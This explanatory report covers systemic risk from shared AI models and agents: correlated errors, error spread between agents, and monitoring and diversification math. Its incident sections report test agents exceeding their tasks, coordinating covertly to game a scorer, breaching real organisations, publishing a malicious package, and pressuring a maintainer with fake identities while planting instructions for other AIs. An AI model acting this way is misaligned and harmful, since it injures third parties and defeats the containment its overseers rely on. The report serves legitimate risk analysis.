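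Several features predicted agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. On Helm, the same company added only 2 points. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. This is a problem for buyers, because the best available second model is likely to be among those whose errors most resemble the first one's.

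Shared errors also affect companies that use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It especially overrated models from its own provider.

To see how this similarity could affect people, the team had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs. In one simulation, 20 employers advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the employers used different language models, about 20% of applicants received no interview. The share would have been 75% if they had all used the same model, and only 0.3% if each had chosen independently at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, so their rejections were not necessarily shared errors.

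The results were less favourable to model diversity in another simulation, where each employer could hire one person and each applicant could take one job. Employers hired the best people when each used the latest model from one of the five companies, even though those models had more similar errors than models picked at random. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst when they all used the same one. However, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted under a single model, because the few it favoured received several offers and could choose.

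The newest models in the hiring test came out in 2024. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar errors, the errors of today's leading models should be more alike than those in the test, but these data cannot confirm it.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

When two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Two models that each get 10% of questions wrong will both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 10% if they fail on the same questions. At 60% agreement, they would give the same wrong answer to 0.6% of all questions in the first case and 6% in the second.

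Models can fail on the same questions simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that half of the letters a hospital receives are clear and half are poor scans, and that each of two models misreads 5% of the clear letters and 45% of the poor ones. Each model is then wrong on 25% of letters overall. If the models' errors are independent among letters of the same scan quality, both models are wrong on 10.25% of letters, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent across all letters.

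In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Once they had allowed for difficulty, the agreement between models shrank considerably, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the earlier study of language models, and Raghavan on the hiring model.

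That would suggest that different models are much more independent than Kim and colleagues believed, but a second experiment casts doubt on this reading. The researchers applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone, which one would expect to be alike, and found almost no similarity. These models tended to fail on the same questions, so the method classed those questions as hard, and that difficulty accounted for most of the agreement. As the researchers added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look alike again. The two experiments cannot show whether the models on Helm are independent or so similar that the method attributes their shared failures to the difficulty of the questions. Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming any link between the models.

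The dispute matters less to a company that wants a second supplier, because the company needs to know how often both models will be wrong on the same case, whether the cause is a poor scan or shared training data. The cause matters, however, to anyone who wants to lower that number, since more varied training data could correct a shared blind spot but would not make a poor scan readable.

### Can developers train models to err differently?

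Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how a developer could train several accurate models on a single dataset and give a different one to each employer. The aim is to make it unlikely that every employer rejects the same qualified applicant.

Training involves random choices, such as a model's starting weights, and sometimes these choices cause the error. Retraining on the same data can then help. If each training run has an independent 20% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, five runs all misjudge her only about 0.03% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for "replicable" training methods, the chance that every run makes the error falls exponentially with the number of runs. These methods almost always produce the same model from different samples of data, as long as the random choices stay fixed.

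Retraining does not help if the problem is in the data. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 applicants holds a rare but valid qualification. A dataset of 1,000 past applicants then has about a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it. If so, every model trained on that dataset may reject applicants with the qualification, yet still score well overall because there are so few of them. With 5,000 past applicants, the chance that the group is missing falls to about 0.7%.

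Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, only more data can bring the chance of joint failure down to γ, the level the developer is willing to accept. The amount of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/γ. Their proofs apply to models that give yes-or-no answers, and the researchers did not test the method on language models. The result still explains why a second supplier may add little protection if its model learned from the same records as the first supplier's.

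### Acting alike without making an error

Investors can harm one another by all doing the same thing, even if each decision looks sensible by itself. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, describes a simulation of such a case, with AI systems as investors in a mutual fund. Each had to decide whether to take its money out early or stay. The more investors leave, the stronger the reason for the rest to leave too, as in a bank run.

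Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error and are related to algorithms common in automated trading. When the fund's investment carried a risk of default, all of them withdrew their money, even in good conditions, when they would have done better to stay. Withdrawing always paid a small, certain amount, while staying sometimes paid nothing, and each time it paid nothing the algorithm became less likely to stay again. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well. *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind the article, reports that without default risk these algorithms behaved much as economic theory predicts, leaving when conditions were bad and staying when they were good.

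Investors run by a large language model never left a fund when conditions were good. In middling conditions, theory says that either everybody can stay or everybody can leave. Instead, some of these investors left and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. They had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs became more similar and they acted alike.

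The number of suppliers is thus a poor guide to whether organisations will act together. In this experiment, copies of one language model behaved differently, and a change in the information they received was enough to make them act alike. The experiment was a stylised game without real money, and the paper gives the researchers' views, not the central bank's.

### From similar errors to actual losses

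None of these studies recorded losses at real organisations. Two models that give the same wrong answers in a test cause joint losses only if organisations use them on similar cases. This is likely in hiring and lending, where one person sends the same application to many places. Two hospitals seldom receive the same referral letter, so to fail together, their models would have to make errors on the same type of letter, and staff would have to miss those errors.

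Whether organisations fail together also depends on timing. A weakness shared by two models can produce errors scattered over months, which each organisation may be able to absorb one at a time, whereas an outage stops everyone's work on the same day. The leaderboard studies compare answers to a fixed list of questions, so they cannot show whether many organisations would be in trouble in the same week.

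Collections of AI incidents do not fill this gap. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study of four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen. The number of cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns that the growth partly reflects more reporting, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, and that insurers should not treat it as an estimate of losses. He thinks insurers can probably cover operational errors with a clear cause and limited damage. Failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure, and he recommends that insurers cap coverage and base their prices on hypothetical scenarios.

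## How does harm spread from AI agents to other agents and organisations?

If a model drops the word "not" when summarising a referral letter, the mistake doesn't affect the patient until somebody relies on the summary, and a doctor who checks the original can still catch it. The doctor is less likely to catch it if the hospital uses an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps. Suppose the agent misreads the letter and orders penicillin from an outside pharmacy. The pharmacy's own agent accepts the order, dispatches the drug and orders replacement stock from a wholesaler. The hospital's error has now spread to two other companies' systems, and correcting the summary will not cancel either order.

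Most research has studied such chains inside a single system, where the researchers control every agent. But in the 2026 incidents, agents reached organisations that had never agreed to deal with them.

### How an error passes through a group of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors, four of which help explain how harm spreads.

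Network effects depend on who passes information to whom. Because the wholesaler supplies hundreds of pharmacies, a mistake by its agent can spread further than the same mistake by one pharmacy's agent. Destabilising dynamics can arise when agents keep reacting to each other. If the wholesaler's agent raises its price after a mistakenly large order, and the pharmacies' agents then order more in case the price rises again, the mistake can lead to a shortage. Emergent agency means a group of agents can pursue or achieve something that none of them would alone. Connections between agents also create security problems, because someone who controls one agent's output can use it to influence the others.

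*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures how the connections between agents affect the spread of an error. The researchers planted a false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. After each message, they recorded the share of agents that had adopted the false statement. Planting the same error each time let them compare arrangements of agents without waiting for a random mistake. In chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, the share rose in steps as one agent after another adopted the notice.

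An agent that receives messages from several others is more exposed, because in the study's model each repeated mention of a claim makes the agent more likely to believe it. If each mention has a 30% chance of convincing an agent that does little checking, three independent mentions convince it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). They look like three confirmations even though they all come from one planted sentence. The experiment starts with an error that the first agent has good reason to trust, so it measures how far such an error spreads, not how often one occurs.

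Later agents can also correct an error. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tests this with chains of two to seven agents, deliberately inserting a factual error early in some of the chains. It measures the change at each step and over the whole chain separately, because small differences compound. If each of the six handovers in a seven-agent chain lets 80% of errors through, only 26% reach the end. If each handover instead increases the number of errors by 10%, the chain ends with 77% more than it started with.

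Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, asked whether tests of single agents can predict what happens in a group. They measured how each agent responds to faulty input and combined the results into a forecast for the whole system, using three Qwen models, six ways of organising the agents and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The forecast and actual rankings of the test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Predicting the outcome directly by regression gave 0.47.

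This is encouraging for a company that runs all its agents itself, because it can find the weak one before connecting them. The hospital could not do the same, because it has no right to test the pharmacy's agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the experiments, researchers decided which agents could communicate. OpenAI's agents set up their own channel in July 2026, and hundreds of them used it to attack the model repository Hugging Face.

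The attack began in a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave messages there.

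METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on the case with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined even when they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

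METR's account illustrates emergent agency. Together the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. These figures are estimates. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

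Agents first reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

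Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the attack. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the first recorded action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last about four and a half days later, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half of those days. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish.

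When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines.

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask about its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files these agents had used, and the two companies linked the agents to the attack. OpenAI blocked the test that day. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use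 of the model that had led the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced another alert to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity brought down the package store. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day.

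Even stopping the agents did not fully contain the problem. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. One group could build on the other's work without the two running at the same time.

### Breaches that Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, models breached a total of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, Irregular, had left them with access.

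| Model | Whom it reached | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target; the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | None of the four runs broke off the attack after the model had identified the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package, including one at a security company | PyPI, the public registry for Python software, removed the package after about an hour |
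| Internal research model | A company that it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | The model stopped once it had identified the target as real |

The software package case came closest to contagion. Mythos 5 published the package so that a fictional company's systems would install it. The security company had nothing to do with the test, but it routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Its scanner ran the code, which sent out the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI removed the package, which prevented new installations but could not undo the theft of the credentials.

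It took people much longer than an hour to learn what had happened. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began its review, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, at least 88 days after the earliest incident. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes.

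Anthropic regards the three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about their situation. That explanation is weaker for Mythos 5. In its reasoning, it first wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was not real. Anthropic calls this behaviour less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

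### Unsanctioned actions at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, caught its incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

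In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. This activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

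Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, but this is a poor estimate of how often the model would take them without outside influence. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used these. As at OpenAI, what one agent left behind made it easier for later agents to cause trouble.

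### Was the testing contractor a common exposure?

All three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in tests run with Irregular, a company that examines unreleased models for several leading developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The OpenAI case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Meta said its model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack.

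Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular. It guessed a password to enter one and found login details for the other two in public repositories. Google says the model stopped by itself each time, before doing further damage. The company confirmed the breaches only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, and said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that the company made sure the three organisations knew about the breaches.

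Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to internet access that it had left on by accident. In one scenario, it had also invented a company name that happened to match a real domain. Models from different developers attacked that domain, so the variety of models did not protect the company that owned it. The contractor was a common exposure because one faulty set-up affected competing developers at about the same time, although their models had little else in common.

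Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue in a single scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejects this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, because a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Anthropic's account supports him, since its three incidents had the open connection in common but came from three different scenarios and hit three different organisations.

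Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. Each developer would see very few cases, which may help explain why a fault that had already caused harm in April went unnoticed until July.

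Sharing a contractor also made the problem easier to fix. Once one customer found it, Irregular could disable the faulty test for everyone. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July.

The contractor does not explain every incident. The attack on Hugging Face started in OpenAI's own test environment, and the AISI incident started in AISI's. These organisations had similar habits rather than a common supplier. They tested highly capable agents without the usual safeguards, and nobody was watching closely enough to intervene as soon as the agents went beyond their task. AISI says its choices about internet access and filters were common practice in the field.

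### Test conditions and ordinary use

The tests differed from ordinary use in several ways. All the agents were told to solve a hacking exercise, an instruction few customers would give. OpenAI's agents ran without the filters and automatic review that protect its products, and the research model that led the attack had been specially trained to persist and to work with other agents. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that the company adds before release. Both companies say the safeguards on their products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. This is plausible, but it is the developers' own judgement.

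Some of these conditions occur in ordinary use. Companies give agents internet access and passwords, and sometimes a task that turns out to be impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, is also sold commercially, though with more safeguards. The incidents show what such agents can do when controls are missing, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how likely its own agent is to do something similar. AISI says it cannot yet estimate this either.

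The distinction made little difference to the organisations that the agents attacked. They had not agreed to take part in a test, and the intrusions into their systems were real.

### Why this was not yet systemic failure

Harm crossed from one organisation to another in these cases. By the definitions from finance, it would have become systemic if most organisations of a certain kind had failed together or the public had lost a service it needed. Neither happened. Hugging Face lost control of some internal data and credentials, OpenAI reported no effect on its customers, and the malicious package ran on only 15 systems.

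The chains were also short. The package passed from a public registry to a security company and gave the model access to more of that company's systems, but Anthropic does not report that the harm spread to the company's customers. Such harm would keep spreading by itself only if each affected system passed it to more than one other on average.

The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but they were looking for information about a scorer and had no obvious reason to alter public models. Hugging Face also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. If the agents had altered a popular model, the change could have spread through models derived from it to organisations that had never heard of the test.

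The AISI agent, by contrast, did try to create further links by planting instructions where it expected other companies' AI systems to find and follow them. AISI found that the most serious attempts failed, several of them narrowly, and that their failure depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier.

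## Can diversification, separation or fast detection remove a shared risk?

In several of the 2026 incidents, alert staff and monitoring systems stopped the agents before the damage became widespread. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that such vigilance cannot deal with the most serious risks. They claim that when many AI agents run on one model, whether the agents belong to one company or to thousands, they share a risk that "cannot be diversified, detected away, or reversed", and that only structural measures taken beforehand can lower it.

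Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board. Their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They chose its numbers to illustrate the results. The argument is mathematical, so its value depends on how well its assumptions fit real organisations.

### Why a shared shock does not average out

Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst cases. At the 95% level, this is the average loss over the worst 5 months in every 100.

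Suppose errors cost an organisation 1 in an average month. In one month out of 100, a faulty update to a shared model costs every organisation a further 100. Across thousands of organisations, individual good and bad luck nearly cancels out, so the average loss per organisation is about 1 in an ordinary month and 101 in the bad one. The average over all 100 months is 2. The worst five months are the bad one and four ordinary ones, so ES is (101 + 4)/5 = 21. Without the faulty update, both the average and ES would be 1.

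In general, as the number of organisations grows, ES tends to

M·p/(1 − t) + m

where M is the size of the common shock, p its probability, t the level (here 0.95) and m the ordinary loss. The formula holds as long as p is no greater than 1 − t. The number of organisations does not appear in it, so a thousand more users of the same model would not bring the figure below 21.

Value at risk, an older measure, would not reflect the faulty update at all, because it gives only the loss at the edge of the worst 5%, which is about 1 in this example.

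Having many agents still removes the part of the risk specific to each one. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover bad outcomes. The reserve per agent falls to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 run on one base model.

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of p, and there is little data to base that estimate on. In the example, ES would be 3 if the shock came once in 1,000 months and 101 if it came once in 20. Nagaraj and Lee admit that an operator may have seen one such event or none in its history. They recommend testing a range of assumed values and using the framework to understand the structure of the risk, not to forecast it.

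The probability may also depend on how many organisations use the model. An attacker who can harm all of them through that model has more reason to try when there are more of them. If the attacker's effort raises p from 1% to 2%, ES goes from 21 to 41, so more users make each user less safe. This assumes that the attacker's gain grows with the number of users while the attack becomes no harder or riskier. A criminal who wants money and fears the attention a nationwide outage would attract may prefer smaller targets.

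### More agents or more models?

The claim that shared risk "cannot be diversified" is about adding agents that use the same model. It doesn't cover spreading organisations over several models, and Nagaraj and Lee themselves recommend depending less on any single model. The table extends the example to several models with equal numbers of users. Each model independently has a 1 in 100 chance of a faulty update in any month.

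| Number of models | Chance that all fail in the same month | ES, worst 5% of months | ES, worst 1% of months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 21 | 101 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 21 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 21 | 27.5 |
| 10 | Practically zero | 11.9 | 15.4 |

With two models, a failure affects half as many organisations but happens about twice as often. All these failures still fall within the worst 5% of months, so the 5% column doesn't change until there are more than five models. The worst 1% improves as soon as there is a second model, because it no longer consists entirely of months in which every organisation is affected.

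The second model is therefore more valuable if a total failure is much worse than two partial ones, for example because no hospital is left to take urgent patients. The formula leaves out this extra harm because it adds up each organisation's losses separately.

The table also assumes that the models fail independently, which the evidence on shared wrong answers gives reason to doubt. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how much pooling different models helps. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how much each model bought or sold. They then subtracted the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If what remains has variance σ² for a single model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average of N models is

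(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks only the first term. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging seven models would therefore leave a variance of about 0.012, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent. More capable models had more strongly correlated decisions, and sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation.

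Some of what Ross and colleagues call the models' correlated errors may be good judgement. The scenarios also varied in price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and the team did not subtract the models' responses to these. Models that react sensibly to the same bad news would look correlated too.

Their market simulation shows that acting alike can be harmless, or even useful, as long as the shared information is accurate. When AI traders received accurate information about an asset's value, prices followed that value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. In another version, every trader also received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI. Each simulated market used copies of a single model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture of models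 would have resisted the false comments.

### When does a fault spread from agent to agent?

A common shock reaches everyone directly. For contagion, Nagaraj and Lee use an epidemic model in which agents are linked at random and a fault starts with one agent. The spread depends on b, the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a link passes the fault on. If each agent exchanges messages with 10 others and each link has a 15% chance of passing the fault on, b is 1.5.

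Let S be the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches. An average agent then has bS links through which the fault would arrive, and the chance that it has none is exp(−bS). Since the agents that escape make up 1 − S of the total,

S = 1 − exp(−bS)

If b is 1.5, the solution is about 58%. A fault that starts with a random agent has a 58% chance of setting off an outbreak of this size, and otherwise it dies out early. If b is below 1, the only solution is zero and no large outbreak occurs. Cutting the chance of transmission from 15% to 9%, for example by using models that don't share the same vulnerability, would lower b to 0.9. A fault would then reach about 10 agents on average, even in a system of a million.

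Separation limits the damage by confining a fault to the segment where it starts. If the operator divides the agents into four equal, sealed segments, b can still be 1.5 within each, but a fault that starts in one segment can reach at most 58% of that quarter, or about 15% of all agents. A fault that starts in two segments can reach 29% of all agents, and one that starts in all four can reach 58%, the same as without separation.

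This limitation is serious when the segments share a model, because a faulty update reaches all of them at once. An attacker may also be able to start in several places.

A system also needs a margin below the threshold. If b is 0.8, an attacker who makes transmission 25% more likely raises b to 1. The exact threshold also depends on how the links are arranged. Nagaraj and Lee assume that links are spread at random, but a hub such as the wholesaler's agent in the pharmacy example can keep an outbreak going even if most agents have few links.

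Agents that can write to each other give a fault a second way to spread. A compromised agent may not need a password if it can persuade another agent that a request is legitimate, much as the agent in the AISI incident left instructions for others to follow. Suppose that b is 0.8 for technical links and 0.4 for persuasion. If an agent compromised either way can compromise others both ways, the combined b is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of agents, even though each value alone is below 1. If agents compromised by persuasion can only persuade others, no large outbreak occurs at these values. Nobody has measured which assumption fits deployed agents better.

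An outbreak can also spread by persuasion between technically separated segments. If b for persuasion alone is 1.2 and any agent can address any other, a large outbreak reaches at least 31% of agents, no matter how many segments the network has. An operator would have to restrict who can send instructions to whom, as well as who can log in where.

### Links that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

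In the epidemic model, more links always mean more danger. Research on banks is more mixed, because links between banks also spread losses more thinly. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, calls such networks "robust-yet-fragile" and discusses work by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), who studied how a shock to one bank passes through a network of unsecured loans. *Systemic risk in dynamical networks with stochastic failure criterion* (2014), citing an early version of their work, reports that more links make the system more stable when shocks are below a threshold, but that the same links can spread larger shocks.

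A simplified example shows both effects. Ten banks each have capital of 10, and one fails, leaving its creditors with a loss. In one arrangement, the failed bank owes equal amounts to the other nine. In the other, the banks form two separate groups of five, and it owes equal amounts to the four others in its group.

| Loss to creditors | All ten banks linked | Two separate groups of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
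| 45 | Each creditor loses 5; none fails | Each creditor loses 11.25; all four fail |
| 180 | Each creditor loses 20; all nine fail | Each creditor loses 45; all four fail, but the other group survives |

Separation makes a small loss worse but contains a large one. A regulator therefore needs to know how large a shock to expect, as well as how many links there are, to tell which arrangement is safer.

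Links between banks provide protection by dividing losses, so when nine creditors share a loss of 45, each loses 5. But a false statement is just as false when nine AI agents receive it. Links through which agents copy information therefore offer little of this protection unless the agents also check each other's work.

When organisations share spare capacity, the links between them are more like those between banks. If one hospital loses its software, its neighbours can each take a few patients. But if most hospitals in the region lose theirs, the same arrangement sends all the patients to the few that still work, which may then become overloaded.

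### Agents that respond to one another

Agents may also react to what others are doing without receiving a fault from them. Suppose that each agent adds a fraction r of its peers' average loss to its own, for example by selling because others are selling. If the average loss without this reaction would be u, the actual average x satisfies x = u + rx, so

x = u/(1 − r)

Nagaraj and Lee call 1/(1 − r) the social multiplier. When r is 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so ES in the faulty-update example rises from 21 to 42. If there is no common shock and r stays constant, the average loss doubles from 1 to 2, and ES in a large group equals that average. Imitation at a constant r therefore makes an existing shared risk larger but does not create one.

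Interaction between agents can create a shared risk if they imitate each other more under stress. Suppose that every agent runs on a different model and no two share a fault, but r rises from 0 to 0.5 in one stressful month out of 100. The average loss is then 1 in calm months and 2 in the stressful one. ES is 1.2, compared with an overall average of 1.01, and adding more agents does not close the gap. Using different models does not reduce this risk, because it comes from how the agents interact.

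With these numbers, the effect is tiny compared with that of the faulty update, but it grows as imitation approaches its limit. If r reaches 0.9 in the stressful month, that month's loss is 10 and ES is 2.8.

No experiment has yet tested whether real agents become more willing to imitate others under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models replaced finance professionals in a test of herd behaviour. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. When told explicitly to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so their willingness to imitate depends partly on instructions.

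If the conjecture is right, separating the agents into groups reduces the extra risk, but the risk falls slowly as groups are added. In the paper's numerical example, 16 groups remove about four-fifths of it and 64 groups remove about nine-tenths. This requires each group's stressful periods to occur independently of the others', which is hard to arrange when a market crash affects everyone.

### When is detection fast enough?

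Nagaraj and Lee are much more positive about detection if the harm is reversible. Monitoring can then work if noticing a problem and reacting to it takes less time than the agent takes to leave its safe range.

In the paper's example, a trading agent starts to build up too large a position and will reach its limit in 20 seconds. No single reading proves that something is wrong, so the monitor needs about 35 readings to be reasonably sure. If it takes a reading every tenth of a second, it detects the problem after about 3.5 seconds and can stop the agent in time. If it takes one every 30 seconds, it needs more than 17 minutes, and a better alarm would help little with readings this infrequent.

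More monitors do not always help, because a false entry in a log can mislead every monitor that reads it. The formula that Ross and colleagues used for traders also applies here. When the errors of different monitors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of monitors can reduce the variance of their combined reading below half that of a single monitor. An independent source of information, such as the pharmacy's delivery records alongside the hospital agent's own log, can help more than several extra monitors that read the same log.

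For irreversible harm, the paper reaches its most pessimistic result. Suppose that an irreversible action costs 100, and that half of the exposed agents take it when a shared fault strikes, while no agent takes it otherwise. With the same 1 in 100 chance of a fault and the same 95% level, ES tends to

10 × g(1 − c)

where g is the share of agents exposed to the fault and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 (none) to 1 (the action is impossible). If every agent is exposed and nothing prevents the action, the result is 10. Exposing only half of the agents lowers it to 5, and so does making the action impossible in half of the cases. Doing both lowers it to 2.5. If some agents also take the action in ordinary months, that adds a baseline which neither measure removes in this model.

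Detection does not appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume it acts only after the irreversible step. They also ran a simulation in which stronger detection made no difference, but it was built on the same assumption, so the result is not evidence about real systems.

Nagaraj and Lee concede in their first chapter that the result weakens if a reviewer can block an irreversible action before it happens. If reviewers stopped nine out of ten such actions in time, the 10 in the example would fall to 1. This assumes that reviewers could keep up when every organisation had the same problem on the same day, which is when Nagaraj and Lee expect review to work worst. Even so, they accept that the result depends on how a system is built and is not a universal law.

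Part of the disagreement is about what the word "prevention" covers. Suppose the pharmacy holds every order from an AI agent for an hour before dispatching the drug. Nagaraj and Lee would count this delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. But the delay protects the patient only if somebody checks the order and notices the mistake, which is detection. Nagaraj and Lee do establish the narrower point that no response, however fast, can stop an action that is complete as soon as it begins, but designers can often avoid creating such actions.

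### A test with staged release

In a staged release, a few users get an update first, and access widens only if no fault appears. Separation and detection can therefore work together, even against irreversible harm.

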